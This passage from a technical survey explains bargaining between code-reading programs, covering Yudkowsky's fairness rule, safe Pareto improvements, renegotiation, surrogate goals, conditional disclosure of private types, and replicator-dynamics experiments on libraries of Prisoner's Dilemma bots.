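The rule penalises an honest difference of opinion in the same way as an attempt at exploitation. Suppose Column and Row are both sincere, but Column believes it deserves 60 and Row believes in an even split. They still get nothing about one time in six, and their expected payoffs add up to about 83 instead of 100.

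The loss is greater if each agent believes that it deserves 60. Row then regards 40 as Column's fair share, so it accepts a demand for 60 with probability just under 2/3. Column expects about 40 and Row about 26.7, so a third of the total is lost. Row could avoid the loss by accepting sincere demands in full, but designers would then have a reason to build programs that sincerely held a self-serving standard. Row could confirm that standard by reading the program's code, but the code would not reveal why the designer chose it.

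In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed reducing the loss by giving each player the share that the other considers fair for it. If Column thinks a fair split is 60 for itself and 40 for Row, and Row thinks it is 50 each, Column gets 50 and Row gets 40. Column does as well as it would under random acceptance, and Row does better. But each player's standard then affects only the other's payoff, and another commenter objected that a player could cut the other's share out of spite or as a threat without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who claims too much also loses a little.

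According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can be efficient without giving players an incentive to lie about what they value. Yudkowsky designed his rule to give up as little efficiency as possible while keeping the incentives stable. Programs might recover some of the remaining loss by renegotiating after their demands clash, provided that the chance to renegotiate doesn't encourage them to demand more at the start.

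## Safe Pareto improvements on failed bargaining

Players who can't agree on how to divide the gains may still agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves none of them worse off than the original way of playing, whatever they believe about how the original play would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for players who have representatives play for them.

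An ordinary compromise is not safe in this sense. In Chicken, two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 2. But a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 3 from going straight. If both are sure, both refuse the coin toss and crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that even a driver who isn't sure has a reason to claim to be sure, to get a better deal.

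### Delegating a changed game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A country can send its army or only its leader, and in either case it can demand the desert or refrain. A country without an army loses 5 to a country with one, so sending the leader alone is strictly dominated. Commissions that simply do their best therefore send armies and play this game:

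| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send only their leaders, the payoffs are the same, except that when both make demands, they no longer go to war and each gets 1.

The parliaments can use this difference by telling their commissions to send only the leaders, but to treat two clashing demands as if they gave each side −3, perhaps by tying the commissioners' pay to the table above. The commissions then face the same decision as before. If they would have gone to war, they now make the same two demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All the other outcomes are worth the same as before.

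Neither parliament needs to know how likely war was. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain is 4 if war was certain, and neither country loses if war was impossible.

The argument makes two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions does not affect how they play.
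- Once no dominated actions remain, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are "isomorphic", if one can be turned into the other by renaming actions and rescaling each player's payoffs.

The second assumption could fail if the names of the actions matter. A commission might demand the desert more readily when it knows no soldiers are involved, even if its pay is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer set such context effects aside.

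Each parliament's instruction must also depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded. Each parliament can tell its commission to play the changed game if the other has given an analogous instruction, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can implement any safe Pareto improvement in this way if the default gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

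However, an improvement on the default may not be the best alternative to it. Aliceland could order its commission to demand the desert with an army whatever Bobbesia does, hoping that Bobbesia will back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda attributes this objection to Oesterheld, who calls it a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. One response is to look for a change that improves on any program a player might have chosen, not only the default.

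### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues take this approach in the program game. Their players have beliefs about each other's programs and maximise their expected payoffs, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's players are unwilling to put probabilities on what their representatives will do. Each player takes the program it would otherwise have submitted, called its default, and adds a renegotiation step:

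```
Renegotiator(opponent_text):
    if the opponent is not a renegotiation program:
        return my default's action against the opponent
    outcome = what our two defaults do against each other
    if we both propose the same replacement for outcome:
        return my part of the replacement
    else:
        return my part of outcome
```

A program's proposed replacement must be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces.

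Suppose that two players are dividing 100 units and that both use Insist, which always demands 60, as their default. Both also propose to replace any clash with 40 each. The programs then do the following:

1. Each reads the other's code and finds a renegotiation step.
2. Each works out that the defaults would demand 60 + 60 = 120, which leaves both players with nothing.
3. Each finds that the other proposes the same replacement, 40 each.
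4. Each demands 40, so both players get 40 instead of 0, and 20 units go unclaimed.

If Column's default demand had been only 40, the demands would have been compatible and Row would have kept its 60. Adding the step therefore doesn't require Row to lower its demand.

A player might still worry that other programs will treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that, if no renegotiation takes place, the other program will respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default inside it. Adapt doesn't do this, because it gives way only to a program whose text matches Insist's. Adding a renegotiation step to Insist changes its text, so Adapt demands 50, the demands total 110, and both players get nothing. To satisfy the assumption, Adapt would have to look for Insist inside the longer program.

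Under the assumption, adding the renegotiation step can't lower a player's expected payoff. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, the player gets what its default would have got. If the proposals match, the player gets at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that players will always renegotiate if they choose to do so whenever it doesn't lower their expected payoff.

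### What each player is guaranteed

Both programs might renegotiate but propose different replacements. If Row proposes 50 each after a clash and Column proposes 60 for itself and 40 for Row, both programs fall back on demanding 60, and both players get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The players have to agree on an improvement, and each may hold out for the one it prefers. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Two parties would rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it, but one accepts only a lottery that reflects each side's chance of winning the war, while the other insists on equal chances, so they may go to war.

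DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap. The players must coordinate on the same rule, as they must on a programming language, but they have no reason to bargain over it, because they can achieve the same outcomes under another rule by naming different sets.

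The guarantee is each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the "Pareto meet minimum". Suppose each player must demand between 40 and 60 units. The efficient outcomes then range from 40 for Row and 60 for Column to the reverse, so the minimum is 40 each. If the programs would otherwise clash and get nothing, each can add the following outcomes to its set:

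- Row adds every outcome that gives Column exactly 40 and Row between 40 and 60.
- Column adds every outcome that gives Row exactly 40 and Column between 40 and 60.

The two additions have one outcome in common, 40 each. Neither designer had to know what the other would propose.

The theorem applies to any pair of programs that are best choices given their designers' beliefs but leave someone below the minimum. If both designers extend their programs in this way, the new programs are still best choices given the same beliefs, and both players get at least the minimum. The theorem assumes that players can choose from a continuous range of actions and that adding outcomes which are at least as good for both never makes the rule select something worse for either. It also requires the players to be certain of two things:

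- A program that never renegotiates treats a program with such sets exactly as it would treat its default.
- If a player adds only outcomes of the kind described above, the other program won't withdraw any outcome that it would otherwise have accepted. At most, it will add outcomes of the same kind.

The second belief seems reasonable because Row's additions never give Column more than the larger of its minimum and what it would have got without them. In the example, Column could have had 40 by giving in completely.

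The guarantee's value depends on the game. If the players can demand anything from 0 to 100, one efficient outcome gives Row nothing and another gives Column nothing. The guaranteed minimum is then 0 each, no better than a clash. If a clash instead gave each player −30, the guarantee would raise their payoffs from −30 to 0. It is most useful when failure is worse for both players than surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which the players would avoid if both would rather give in to any demand than be annihilated.

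### Why the guarantee stops there

In the example with demands between 40 and 60, both players would prefer 50 each to 40 each. Row might still refuse to include an even split in its set, because a program that would otherwise settle for 40 might then hold out for 50.

Suppose Row believes that Column's program is one of two kinds. A flexible program insists on 50 if Row's program would agree to an even split, but otherwise accepts 40 and lets Row have 60. A firm program never accepts Row's 60–40 split, though it does accept the guaranteed minimum of 40 each. If Row's program would agree to an even split, Row gets 50 from either kind. If it wouldn't, Row gets 60 from a flexible program and 40 from a firm one. Row therefore does better to leave out the even split if it thinks Column's program is more likely to be flexible than firm.

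If both designers reason this way, each gets 40 units, and 20 go unclaimed. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, the players get no more than the minimum under some beliefs, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

### Whether a softer failure invites harder demands

Renegotiation is safe for any fixed pair of defaults, but designers who expect to renegotiate may choose different defaults. Suppose again that each designer chooses between Insist and Adapt, and thinks the other will submit Adapt with probability *f*. Without renegotiation, Insist is better only if *f* is above 0.8. If both programs replace a clash with an outcome worth 40 to each designer, the expected payoff from Insist is 60*f* + 40(1 − *f*) = 40 + 20*f*. Adapt still yields 40 + 10*f*, so Insist is now better whenever *f* is above 0.

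If both designers therefore choose Insist, they get 40 each. That is less than the 48 each expected in the equilibrium without renegotiation, where each submitted Insist one time in five. Renegotiation gives them 40 instead of nothing when they clash, but it also makes them clash every time.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects players to anticipate this and to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. Its agenda, which dates from 2026, describes two ways to make that condition precise:

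- **Participation independence:** a player demands what it would have demanded if the other player had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a player demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other player would not take part.

The renegotiation programs above satisfy participation independence when the designers commit independently, because each program makes its default demand whether or not the other renegotiates. They can still violate foreknowledge independence. A designer may submit Insist only because she expects to lose little from a clash, and would have submitted Adapt if she had known the other program wouldn't renegotiate. The Center leaves open whether players need this stronger condition. It says some researchers consider the condition important, although the exact argument for it is unclear.

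The agenda also credits Lukas Finnveden with finding a flaw in the algorithm behind the guaranteed minimum. Suppose Column would have accepted an even split because holding out for 60 risked getting nothing. Once Row's program offers the minimum to any program that renegotiates, Column risks only a drop from 50 to 40, so it may hold out for 60. This undermines the assumption that Column won't withdraw outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. The agenda proposes that Row offer the minimum only to programs that don't bargain harder because of the offer. The Center thinks this will probably work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

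A player could also refuse to renegotiate and demand more from any player who will. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out with their assumptions about beliefs, arguing that a program that refuses to renegotiate has no reason to treat a renegotiation program differently from the default inside it. The Center is less sure, because a program might base its demand on a crude signal, such as whether the other program ever renegotiates.

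### Commitments that others can check

To renegotiate safely, a program needs information about both what the other program will do and what it would have done in other circumstances. Otherwise it can't detect whether the other program has raised its demand because renegotiation is available. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume full transparency and leave weaker forms to future work.

A surrogate goal might require less inspection. It makes an agent care about something harmless as much as it cares about what others might threaten. In the blackmail case described earlier, the designers could make the agent mind the deletion of a worthless file as much as the release of the virus. The researcher could then demand the same money by threatening to delete the file, and carrying out that threat if the agent refused would not cause $150 million of damage to each side. According to *Implementing surrogate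 goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the threatener is indifferent between the two threats if the agent cares equally about both. The Center's version makes the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, which gives the threatener a reason to switch.

The threatener still has to believe that the agent really has the new goal. The Center wants to find out whether it would be enough to verify that the goal has changed and that the agent fully controls the bargaining, without checking how the agent would have behaved otherwise.

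Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, avoid the need to inspect anyone's reasoning. Their players first play a "token game", in which each writes down an action and they reveal their choices together. They commit in advance to what they will really do after each pair of choices. Anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the commitment, so a court or their reputations can enforce it.

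Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper adds payments between the players. In one version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 6 if it is Row and 5 if it is Column, and the driver who swerves gets 1. Suppose only Column writes "straight" in the token game. On the road, Row then goes straight and Column swerves, which gives Row 6 and Column 1, and Row pays Column 4. Row ends up with 2 instead of 1, and Column still gets 5. Similar rules raise Row's payoff from −9 to −6 if both write "straight", and from 3 to 3.6 if both write "swerve". Row's new payoffs are all 0.8*v* + 1.2, where *v* is the original payoff, so the token game has the same structure as the original and the players should play it the same way.

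Payments alone can't help Aliceland and Bobbesia. All their peaceful outcomes have the highest possible total payoff, 2, so any payment that benefited one country would harm the other. They can't simply keep the gains from avoiding war either, because a clash would then be less harmful to them and they might demand the desert more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the countries sell an outsider the gains from avoiding war before they play. The countries promise to stay at peace whatever they write, and to pay the buyer 8 if both write "demand". Each country then gets 1 from peace and pays 4, which leaves it with −3, as in a war. A buyer who thinks there is a one in sixteen chance that both will write "demand" should pay up to 0.5 for the promise. If the countries split that price, each gains 0.25 whatever they write, and its expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The buyer may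 lose money, as with any bet. The scheme also requires that the buyer can't influence the countries, that they make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price doesn't change their beliefs about each other.

To test how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments offered improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments let one player gain at the other's expense, which tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt.

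### When to commit

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players commit independently, so that neither can influence the other by going first. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on this assumption, but it has yet to check the details. Timing may matter more for surrogate goals. If an agent fixes its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, whoever sets the demands knows that carried-out threats will do no real harm, and so has less reason to be moderate. The agent may therefore have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment.

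Earlier decisions can also make a safe Pareto improvement impossible. A program that is irrevocably committed to demanding 60 and ignoring all proposals can't renegotiate, even if both sides would gain. The Center gives the example of an AI system whose developers forbid it to change its values without human approval. If it later faced a conflict when no human could be reached, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case, which it thinks would add little risk of the system acquiring values its developers don't want.

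## Private information behind readable code

A program can read every line of its opponent's code and still not know what the opponent will do, because the action may depend on facts that the code doesn't contain. Suppose this program bargains over territory on behalf of a country:

```
Respond(offer):
    p = our chance of winning a war, from a sealed file
    if offer >= 100 * p - 10:
        return ACCEPT
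    else:
        return FIGHT
```

A rival can read the rule but not the value of *p*, which is in the file. With a copy of the program, the rival can run it only on guesses about *p*, and can prove only what the program does for each possible value. Game theorists use the word "type" for a player's private facts, such as its strength, its costs or how much it values a good.

### An offer that is best on average

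The standard example is a model of war from *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2011). Row and Column dispute a territory worth 100. Row makes one offer, and Column either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. With the numbers used here, Column wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. War is therefore worth 20 to a weak Column and 60 to a strong one, and Column accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as war. Row knows all this except Column's type, and believes Column is strong with probability 0.25.

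| | Column is weak (75%) | Column is strong (25%) | Row's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row offers 20** | Peace: 80, 20 | War: 20, 60 | 65 |
| **Row offers 60** | Peace: 40, 60 | Peace: 40, 60 | 40 |

Row does better on average by offering 20, so there is a war whenever Column is strong. The war is Pareto-inefficient, even though Row reasoned correctly, because an offer of 70 would have given each side 10 more. In general, the low offer is better for Row if the probability that Column is strong is below *g*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is the difference between the two types' chances of winning and *c* is the two sides' combined cost of war as a share of the prize. Here that threshold is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3.

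### Why Column can't simply say that it is strong

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that private information cannot explain a war by itself, since both sides would gain by sharing it. An explanation also has to show what stops them, and one obstacle is the incentive to lie. If Row offered 60 to any Column that claimed to be strong, a weak Column would make the same claim and gain 40, so Row would learn nothing from the claim. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. According to Fearon, German leaders largely discounted such warnings because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate.

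Conditional commitments don't remove this obstacle. Suppose Row and Column can sign any deal, but nobody can check Column's strength. A deal that always avoids a fight must give both types of Column the same share on average, because otherwise the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other. A strong Column won't accept less than 60, which leaves Row at most 40. Row would refuse such a deal because it can expect an average of 50 by fighting both types.

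A deal is "incentive compatible" if no type of player gains by pretending to be another type. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows that players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types can reach only incentive compatible payoffs in equilibrium.

This requirement can also rule out efficiency in ordinary trade. A buyer gains by understating what a good is worth to her, and a seller by overstating what it is worth to him. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that in general no incentive compatible procedure that both would willingly join can bring about every worthwhile sale, unless an outsider contributes money. The result assumes that each person's benefit is the value of the good plus or minus the money paid. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes this assumption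 and finds that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

### Unravelling

The problem can disappear if players can prove their types. Suppose a seller owns an asset worth 20, 60 or 100, each equally likely, and can show buyers an audit that proves its value. Buyers pay what they expect the asset to be worth.

1. If no seller showed an audit, buyers would pay the average, 60. A seller whose asset is worth 100 would therefore show hers.
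2. Buyers would then expect an asset without an audit to be worth 20 or 60, and would pay 40. A seller whose asset is worth 60 would now show his audit too.
3. Only assets worth 20 would remain, so buyers would infer the value from the seller's silence.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this "unravelling" argument in 1981. By the same reasoning, Row and Column avoid the war if Column can prove its strength at no cost. A strong Column loses nothing by proving it, and Row then offers it 60. If Column proves nothing, Row infers that it is weak and offers 20.

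The argument depends on buyers being able to infer from a seller's silence that he has something to hide. Suppose that only half of the sellers have an audit, and that buyers can't tell which. A seller whose audit values his asset at 20 can then stay silent and pass for a seller who has no audit. Buyers pay 50 when they see no audit, so he gets 30 more than his asset is worth. Unravelling also stops early if proof is expensive. If an audit costs 30, a seller whose asset is worth 100 still does better by showing one, which leaves him with 70. A seller whose asset is worth 60 would keep only 30, so he does better to stay silent and accept 40.

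An agent that proves its strength may also reveal information that can be used against it. Fearon notes that states rarely publish their war plans, because an adversary who knew them would fight more effectively. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds such a secret to the war model. Column has a weak point in one of two places, and Row can make a sneak attack on either, whether or not there is a war. Suppose that Row gains 5 and Column loses 15 if the attack succeeds, while Row loses 10 if it attacks the wrong place. Row would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who measure Column's strength would also see the weak point. A strong Column that let them in would get an offer of 60 and then lose 15 in the attack, leaving it with 45. It does better to keep them out and fight, which gives it 60 on average.

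An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, cites a general condition under which all private information is revealed, which is that there must be no cycle of types in which each would like to be mistaken for the next. The weak point creates such a cycle, because a country vulnerable in one place would like Row to believe it is vulnerable in the other. The same version suggests that AI agents could face this problem if an agent could prove a fact about itself only by handing over its source code or all the weights of its neural network.

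### Disclosure on conditions

Column would let the inspectors in if it knew that Row could not exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let players make disclosure itself conditional. Their game goes as follows:

1. Chance draws each player's type from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees only its own type.
2. Each player submits a commitment device, without seeing the others' devices.
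3. Each device reads the other devices and decides, for each of the other players, whether to prove its owner's type to that player or reveal nothing. It cannot present a false type.
4. Each device then chooses an action, which can depend on the other devices, on the types their owners have disclosed, and on a shared random signal.

In the war example, the two sides might aim for a deal that gives Column 22 if it is weak and 66 if it is strong, with no sneak attack. Row would keep 78 or 34, an average of 67. Row and both types of Column would do better than before. The deal is not incentive compatible, since a weak Column would gain by passing for a strong one, but Column's device has to prove its type.

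Neither side gains by switching to another device. Column's device discloses Column's type only if Row's device is the one that carries out this deal. Otherwise it fights. If Row submits any other device, Row doesn't learn the weak point and averages at most 50. If Column submits another device, Row's device offers nothing, and Column can do no better than the 20 or 60 it gets by fighting.

The folk theorem generalises this example. It states that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

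- The players could produce it by coordinating their actions if they all knew one another's types. Such payoffs are "feasible".
- Each type of each player expects at least as much as it could get against the harshest punishment the others could impose without knowing its type or revealing their own. Such payoffs are "interim individually rational".

Forges's theorem requires these two conditions and also incentive compatibility. Verifiable disclosure makes incentive compatibility unnecessary, because the devices act on proven types instead of claimed ones.

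DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers only the efficient payoffs that meet the second condition, although they say it covers all of them. Giving Row the whole territory, for example, would be efficient but fails this condition because Column would fight instead. Some efficient outcome always meets it, because the players can start from any equilibrium of the original game and replace each wasteful result with one that is better for everyone.

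The second condition also explains why a device should withhold its owner's type from a player who breaks the deal. In earlier work by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, devices disclose their owners' types unconditionally. If Column's device did so, Row could break the deal, attack the weak point during the war and average 55 instead of 50. Row would then break any deal worth less than 55 to it.

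### A program that discloses conditionally

The devices in the theorem recognise each other by exact identity, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton replace them with a program based on grounded simulation, which has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other program, so the chain of simulations ends.

Their program has two modes, one for deciding whether to disclose and one for choosing an action. All the runs at the same depth in the chain share a random number between 0 and 1, and the depth is an "exit level" if its number is below a small value *e*. A run can tell whether its own level and the next are exit levels, but not how deep it is, so a program can't behave well only in simulations. With two players, the program chooses its action like this:

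1. If the next level is an exit level, it runs the other program's disclosure mode but cuts it off if it tries to run anything else. It plays its part of the deal if the other discloses, and punishes otherwise.
2. If the next level isn't an exit level, it runs the other's disclosure mode in full and punishes if the other doesn't disclose.
3. If the other discloses and the program's own level is an exit level, it plays its part of the deal at once.
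4. Otherwise, it also runs the other's action mode. It keeps to the deal if the other does, and punishes if not.

In disclosure mode, the program discloses its private information immediately at an exit level. At other levels, it runs the other player's program in both modes and discloses if that program would disclose and keep to the deal. It also discloses to a player that discloses and is punishing a cheat, so that punishers in larger groups can share what they know.

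Two copies of the program always carry out the deal. Their simulations end at the first two consecutive exit levels, and in every earlier run, the other program then turns out to disclose and cooperate. If *e* is 0.05, reaching two consecutive exit levels takes 420 levels on average. The number of runs roughly doubles at each level, so the program would be far too slow to use unless it could store and reuse results.

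A designer can gain slightly by submitting a different program, because the original sometimes discloses or cooperates without a full check. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the gain is at most *u*[1/(1 − *e*)² − 1], where *u* is the highest payoff any player could get. If *u* is 100, the limit is about 10.8 when *e* is 0.05 and about 2 when *e* is 0.01. The original program also occasionally punishes a willing partner, because cutting off a simulation can stop a program that was about to disclose.

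Sharing the code may also let the other side read the private facts directly. To prevent this, designers could keep the facts in a separate module, as in the program at the start of this section. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's full code and report only what each device decides. If a copy tries to send out anything that a device withheld, the box deletes everything inside it.

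### What goes wrong without each assumption

If players can't prove their types, or can forge the proof, they can only make incentive-compatible deals. In the war example, this leaves some risk of war whatever agreement the two sides sign.

If players can prove their types but must do so unconditionally, a strong Column keeps the inspectors out to protect its weak point, and there is a war a quarter of the time. Column could avoid this if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. But partial proof doesn't always prevent inefficient outcomes. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes a village whose warriors are camped on a mountain; the higher the camp, the tougher the warriors. The village can reveal as much or as little about the camp's location as it likes, but in one equilibrium it stays silent in some cases, and both sides are worse off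 as a result.

Disclosure is also dangerous for Column if Row's commitment isn't binding, because Row gains 5 by attacking once it has seen the weak point. Column therefore needs to understand the device it reads and be assured that the device will control what Row does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their source code or commitment strategies. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have the transparency and commitment abilities their result requires. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks could read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

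The theorem assumes that all players start from the same known probabilities, which determine which deals are acceptable. Players with different starting beliefs may still disagree after they have shown each other everything. Fearon gives the example of two states that can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each is sure that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division satisfies both. He regards such a disagreement between rational states as a sign that they have different information. Disclosure could then resolve it, but might not if the states started from different beliefs.

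Even when every assumption holds, the players can make incompatible demands, as in other bargaining problems. In the war example, a peaceful split could give a strong Column anything from 60 to 80. If the two devices require different splits, Column discloses nothing and the two sides fight.

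## Experiments with program libraries, learning agents and language models

When programs can read each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorems don't establish which equilibrium designers will reach, or what will happen if agents learn their strategies or write their own code. Experiments give some evidence, although each covers only a small range of agents.

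### A library of eight programs

In one set of experiments, Duclaux and colleagues studied two designers who choose from a fixed library of eight programs, each of which receives its opponent's exact source code. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, the library contains:

- TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
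- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with any other program that cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that simply copies its opponent.

The table gives the row program's payoff against each column program:

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
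|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

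The starred payoffs rest on the default assumption, described earlier, that proofs about failed searches don't fit within DUPOC's limit.

Designers may also randomise over programs, which gives infinitely many equilibria. A finite number of "extreme" equilibria, the corner points of this set, determine all the others. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 of them, in three separate groups:

| Extreme equilibria | What each designer submits | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
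|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

The equilibria in the second and third groups are inefficient, even though no program misreads another. Each designer's choice is a best reply to the other's, and neither can reach a better equilibrium by switching alone.

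DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. Suppose a designer submits CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t* and DUPOC otherwise. The other designer earns 2 by cooperating. According to the payoff table, switching to DefectBot would earn 3*c*, so *c* can't exceed 2/3 in equilibrium. Switching to OBot would earn 2*c* + 3*t*, which can't exceed 2 either. Within these limits, *c* + *t* is largest when *c* is 2/3 and *t* is 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DUPOC. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can therefore be part of a cooperative equilibrium only if DUPOC is common enough to make exploiting them unprofitable.

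### Which programs spread

To see which equilibrium a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in game theory. Members of a large population meet at random, and each program becomes more common if it earns more than the population average. If *x*ᵢ is the share of program *i*, *f*ᵢ its expected payoff against a random member and *f̄* the average payoff, the share changes at the rate

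*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of CooperateBot, DefectBot and DUPOC. CooperateBot and DefectBot each expect a payoff of 1, and DUPOC expects 4/3, so DUPOC spreads and the other two decline. DefectBot can exploit only CooperateBot, so it earns less as CooperateBot becomes rarer and eventually dies out. CooperateBot and DUPOC then both earn 2, so their shares stop changing.

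Under this process, a few copies of DUPOC can destabilize the equilibrium in which each player earns 3/2. They also earn 3/2 against the existing mixture, but they earn 2 against each other. The existing programs average only 5/6 against DUPOC, so DUPOC spreads.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, drawing the initial shares of the eight programs uniformly at random. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC survived together in 955 of them. DUPOC survived in every population, with a final share between about 15% and 100%, and in eight populations it was the only survivor.

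These simulations suggest that mutual defection may be easy to escape even though it is an equilibrium. In a population of DefectBots, a few copies of DUPOC lose nothing against DefectBot and gain 2 whenever they meet each other. But their advantage is proportional to their share of the population, so if DUPOC is extremely rare, it may take a very long time to spread.

### Other libraries and assumptions

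The results changed little when Duclaux and colleagues altered the library. Without CUPOD, all 1,000 sampled populations still reached full cooperation. The share fell to 97.5% when they added CupodTrollBot and its counterpart DupocTrollBot. DupocTrollBot defects only against DUPOC, so DefectBot earns a payoff of 3 against it while DUPOC earns 0. This can make DUPOC so rare that it recovers only very slowly, and 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulations ended.

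When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and another conditional program, DIMDID, every population cooperated again. CIMCIC, like DUPOC, cooperates on the basis of proofs, and it plays exactly as DUPOC does against the original eight programs. DupocTrollBot singles out DUPOC but doesn't recognise CIMCIC, so it cooperates with CIMCIC. CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every population and protected the population against DupocTrollBot.

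Duclaux and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the original library with the opposite assumption about the starred payoffs. DUPOC then cooperates with DBot and EBot, so it earns 2 from each instead of 3, and they each earn 2 instead of −1. Full cooperation remained an equilibrium, but two more partly cooperative equilibria appeared. Only 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection at the end.

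All four libraries contain DUPOC, and replicator dynamics can't introduce a program that is missing at the start. A population that began with only the other seven programs could not settle at full cooperation, because DefectBot, OBot or another program would gain by exploiting the cooperators. The simulations show that DUPOC spreads once it is reasonably common, but not why anyone would write it.

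The choice of library also excludes some difficulties. Every copy of DUPOC has the same proof limit, which is always large enough. Duclaux and colleagues argue that a much larger library is unnecessary because adding strictly dominated programs wouldn't change the equilibria. But adding other programs could. If PrudentBot could verify DUPOC and cooperate with it, PrudentBot would earn more than 2 against any mixture of DUPOC and CooperateBot, because it would also exploit CooperateBot. Those mixtures would then no longer be equilibria.

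### How much the programs need to know

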